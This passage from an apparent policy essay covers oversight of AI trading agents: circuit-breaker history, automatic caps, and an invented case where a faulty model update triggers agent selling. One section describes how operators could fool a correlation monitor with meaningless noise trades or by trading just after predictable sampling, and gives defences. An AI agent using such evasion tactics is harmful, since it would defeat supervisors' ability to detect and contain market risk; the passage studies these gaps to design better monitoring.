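Together, the three remedies reduced the tail loss by between 59 and 70 percent under 14 alternative assumptions about the market and the agents, and they had no measurable effect on clients' welfare. In the replay of the 2020 crash, they cut the extra fall that agents caused from 8.6 to 2.5 percentage points.

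However, nobody anticipates the breaker in any run of the simulation. Real traders know the rules, and an operator that expects a cap tomorrow has a reason to sell today. Evidence on whether operators would do so has to come from markets that have actually halted trading.

### How market halts have worked

Circuit breakers have stopped the whole US share market on only five days, for about two hours in all, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and industry advisers. The exchanges introduced breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent in one day. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, the early rules first curbed program trades (large computer-driven orders) and halted all trading only if the fall continued. This is a precedent for slowing AI agents before stopping everyone.

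The first halt came on 27 October 1997, at 2:36 pm, when the Dow was down only 4.54 percent. Trading resumed after half an hour, the index dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes, and a second halt closed the market for the day. The exchanges had set the thresholds too low and too close together, and traders who feared a closure may have hurried to sell. The exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10 percent, which was too high to trigger a halt in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes. A separate rule paused the main share-index futures contract for five seconds, at about the time prices began to recover. Very short pauses are worth testing on agents, although the timing doesn't prove that the pause caused the recovery.

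Under rules dating from 2012, a fall of 7 or 13 percent in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

#### March 2020

The 7 percent breaker tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and the rapid swings in quoted prices soon subsided. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports, however, that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the market reopened, though investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

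The halts also exposed a coordination problem. Each time, the futures exchange heard the news on a conference call and then halted trading manually. This took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts changed hands. Agents could do far more in that time. A cap on agents in one market would similarly need to cover the other places where they could sell the same risk.

#### China's four days

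China's stock market circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. The first halt came at about 1:13 pm that afternoon, and prices plunged again when trading resumed, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). On 7 January, trading halted at about 9:42 am and the market closed for the day at around 10:00, according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* Investors had only about three minutes to trade between the end of the 15-minute halt and the closure.

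The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that night. Its spokesman said the "negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect" (Lee and Shen, 2016, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*). According to BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute, the regulator believed the circuit breaker had amplified volatility. Share prices rose the next day.

#### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

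Economists call such a rush the magnet effect. In a theoretical model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, traders who fear being locked in place their orders earlier as the price nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) reports support for this in Chinese data, where the volume of sell orders grew the longer a share had been illiquid. But heavy selling can also make a share illiquid, so this finding doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

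In the United States, by contrast, the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group also found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent, partly because prices kept falling after the first halt instead of settling near the threshold. Neither finding is conclusive, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had little time to rush trades through beforehand.

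The gap between thresholds may explain some of the difference. After the first halt, a further market move of two percentage points would lock Chinese investors in until the next day, while American investors would face another 15-minute pause only after a further six points. Agents could make a rush to sell worse, because a thousand copies of one model may calculate at the same moment that selling before the cap is profitable.

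### Breeden's guardrails

The Bank runs simulations of herding with the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. In her speech of 30 June 2026, Breeden suggested that these could also be used to explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She didn't propose a threshold or say who would operate the guardrails.

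She also doubted that a person could realistically approve every action by an agent. That makes automatic limits more attractive, but leaves open what should trigger them. Triggering them on correlation allows more time to act than waiting for a meltdown, but the evidence is weaker, so the limits will often apply when nothing is wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to let a correlation alarm trigger only a temporary cap, and to trigger halts only when prices fall.

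### The case for prevention

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, doubt that monitoring can deal with the worst risks. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, they argue that a fault in a shared model reaches every agent at once, so adding agents doesn't dilute it. If the fault leads to an action that nobody can undo, such as a payment sent or an order filled, detecting it afterwards is too late. They conclude that only prevention works, either by removing the agents' ability to take the dangerous action or by having fewer agents depend on one model.

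Their proof rests on an assumption about the irreversible action. It takes no time, and how often it happens depends only on what the agents have permission to do. If h is its average rate per day, the probability of at least one such action in T days is

P = 1 - exp(-hT)

The formula does not include monitoring, so with h at one in 1,000 and 250 trading days, the probability is 22 percent whether the supervisor checks every second or once a month. Halving h, for example by taking the permission away from half the agents, lowers the probability to 12 percent. Trading firms already apply this logic when they block oversized orders before the orders reach the exchange, instead of looking for them afterwards.

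Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. They call monitoring "decisive" for harm that develops gradually and can still be reversed. Their condition for success is that detection and response together take less time than the harm takes to reach its limit. An alarm that takes ten minutes, followed by a cap that takes five, could have interrupted the 45-minute sale that Khandani and Lo inferred took place on 1 August 2007, but would have been too slow to help in the three minutes before China's market closed on 7 January 2016.

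A market crash also consists of thousands of separate trades, unlike a single disastrous payment. Even after a hundred sales that nobody can undo, a cap can still prevent the next ten thousand. The assumption therefore fits one agent wiring away a bank's reserves much better than it fits a wave of selling that builds over an hour.

Delays can move an action from one category to the other. If a large transfer takes effect only after ten minutes, or requires a second confirmation, someone has time to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee count such delays as prevention because they change what the agent can do. But a delay is useful only if somebody is watching during it, so prevention and monitoring often depend on each other.

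Kohli disagrees with Nagaraj and Lee about providers less than it first appears. Nagaraj and Lee want to limit dependence on any one model because a fault in it would spread to all its users, and Kohli's results for a faulty provider support them. For ordinary selling in a falling market, Kohli's simulation suggests that the shared risk rules need attention first. Neither study used data from deployed agents, and Nagaraj and Lee describe their figures as illustrative.

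### Operators who game the measure

Once a high reading brings restrictions, operators have a reason to lower the reading, even by means that don't reduce the risk. They could do this by running agents on servers of different speeds, as noted earlier, or by mixing meaningless trades with the real ones. If every agent adds random orders with the same variance as its real ones, the variance of each agent's orders doubles while the covariance between agents stays the same. A rho of 0.2 then falls to 0.1, and the effective number in a large population rises from five to ten, although the market still faces the same wave of selling.

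The agents' combined net order in dollars is much harder to disguise than rho, because random orders largely cancel out in the total. The cap should therefore depend on that total, with rho helping to explain it. Penalizing rho itself would reward agents for adding the kind of random orders that cost Kohli's simulated clients so much.

Operators can also evade monitoring that is predictable. If the supervisor samples orders at the start of every minute, an operator can trade just afterwards. Nagaraj and Lee address a similar problem by keeping the checks regular but shifting each one by a random amount, which limits the longest gap between checks without revealing when the next one will come. They also show that extra monitors add little if they share a blind spot. Five programs that read the same broker's log will all miss an order that the log omits, so at least one check should use a separate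 record, such as the exchange's.

### Whether to publish the reading

Khandani and Lo expected the next forced sale to do less damage partly because investors now knew how crowded the sector was. That is a good argument for publishing the indicator. An operator can't see other operators' positions, and outsiders can't judge a supervisor's alarms without seeing what triggered them.

A live public reading of the indicator would become another input that agents share. If operators included it in their agents' prompts, every agent would receive the same alarming number in the same minute, and many might respond by selling. The indicator would then have caused the event it was meant to warn of, and the warning would look like a correct forecast.

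It would be safer to share the live figure only among the supervisor, the exchanges and the brokers, and to publish the readings a month later. The supervisor should fix the publication dates in advance, because if it published only in calm periods, people would take any missing reading as a warning. The rules for automatic caps should be public from the start, even though this lets traders anticipate them, because brokers have to build and test the controls. The US market tests its circuit breakers four times a year. An SEC document on the circuit breaker rules also provides for the exchanges to review the mechanism after the market falls 5 percent, which is not enough to trigger a halt. A similar review after every near miss would suit AI agents, because their models change much faster than trading rules.

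### One alarm, from first reading to decision

In this invented case, 1,000 agents trade a group of bank shares, and their effective number is normally 20. The supervisor averages the last 20 one-minute totals and has set the alarm at 10.6. Calm readings fall below that level one time in a hundred.

At 10:00, a provider updates a model that 600 of the agents use. Its customers are switching in stages, so 400 agents get the new version and 200 stay on the old one.

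**10:04.** The 400 agents start selling. Each sells about $5,000 a minute more than usual (one standard deviation), so together they add $2 million a minute. The market can absorb about $1 million a minute without a large fall in price.

The alarm goes off at 10:10, when the effective number falls to 10.2. In normal minutes, the square of the agents' standardised total averages 50,000. The new selling adds 400 squared, or 160,000, in each of the last six minutes, which raises the 20-minute average to 98,000. The effective number is 1,000,000 divided by that average.

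A reading this low could still be due to chance, so the supervisor checks net sales in dollars and the outstanding buy orders. Net sales are twice what the market can absorb, and market makers are offering to buy a third less than usual. Prices are down 1 percent.

At 10:13, the totals for each model version show that the 400 agents on the new version account for nearly all the extra selling. The 200 on the old version, which have similar clients and the same news feed, are trading normally. No company has announced anything. The update is now the most likely cause, though a template that only the first customers use could produce the same pattern.

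**10:15.** The supervisor calls the provider and the largest operators. One operator reports that its agents describe an ordinary dividend payment as a sudden loss. Share prices normally drop by about the amount of the dividend on the first day that new buyers are no longer entitled to it, and the new version seems to treat this drop as bad news. The provider needs until 10:45 to restore the old version.

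Waiting would allow another $60 million of sales. A halt would prevent them, but it would also shut out the investors who are buying and the 600 agents that have done nothing unusual. The supervisor therefore asks the brokers to apply a cap they agreed to months earlier. From 10:18, agents on the new version may together sell no more than a net $500,000 a minute, divided according to their holdings that morning, but they may buy without limit. If the diagnosis is wrong, the cap will have delayed some clients' sales by half an hour.

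The supervisor also decides how the cap will end. Once the old version is running again, brokers will cancel the orders still waiting and let the agents decide again, because releasing more than $40 million of delayed sales at once would recreate the problem. The cap will then end in two steps if net sales stay below $1 million a minute. The supervisor can't use the effective number for that decision because its 20-minute average will include the faulty trades until 11:05. If prices fall 7 percent in the meantime, the exchange's ordinary breaker will automatically halt the market, whatever the cause.
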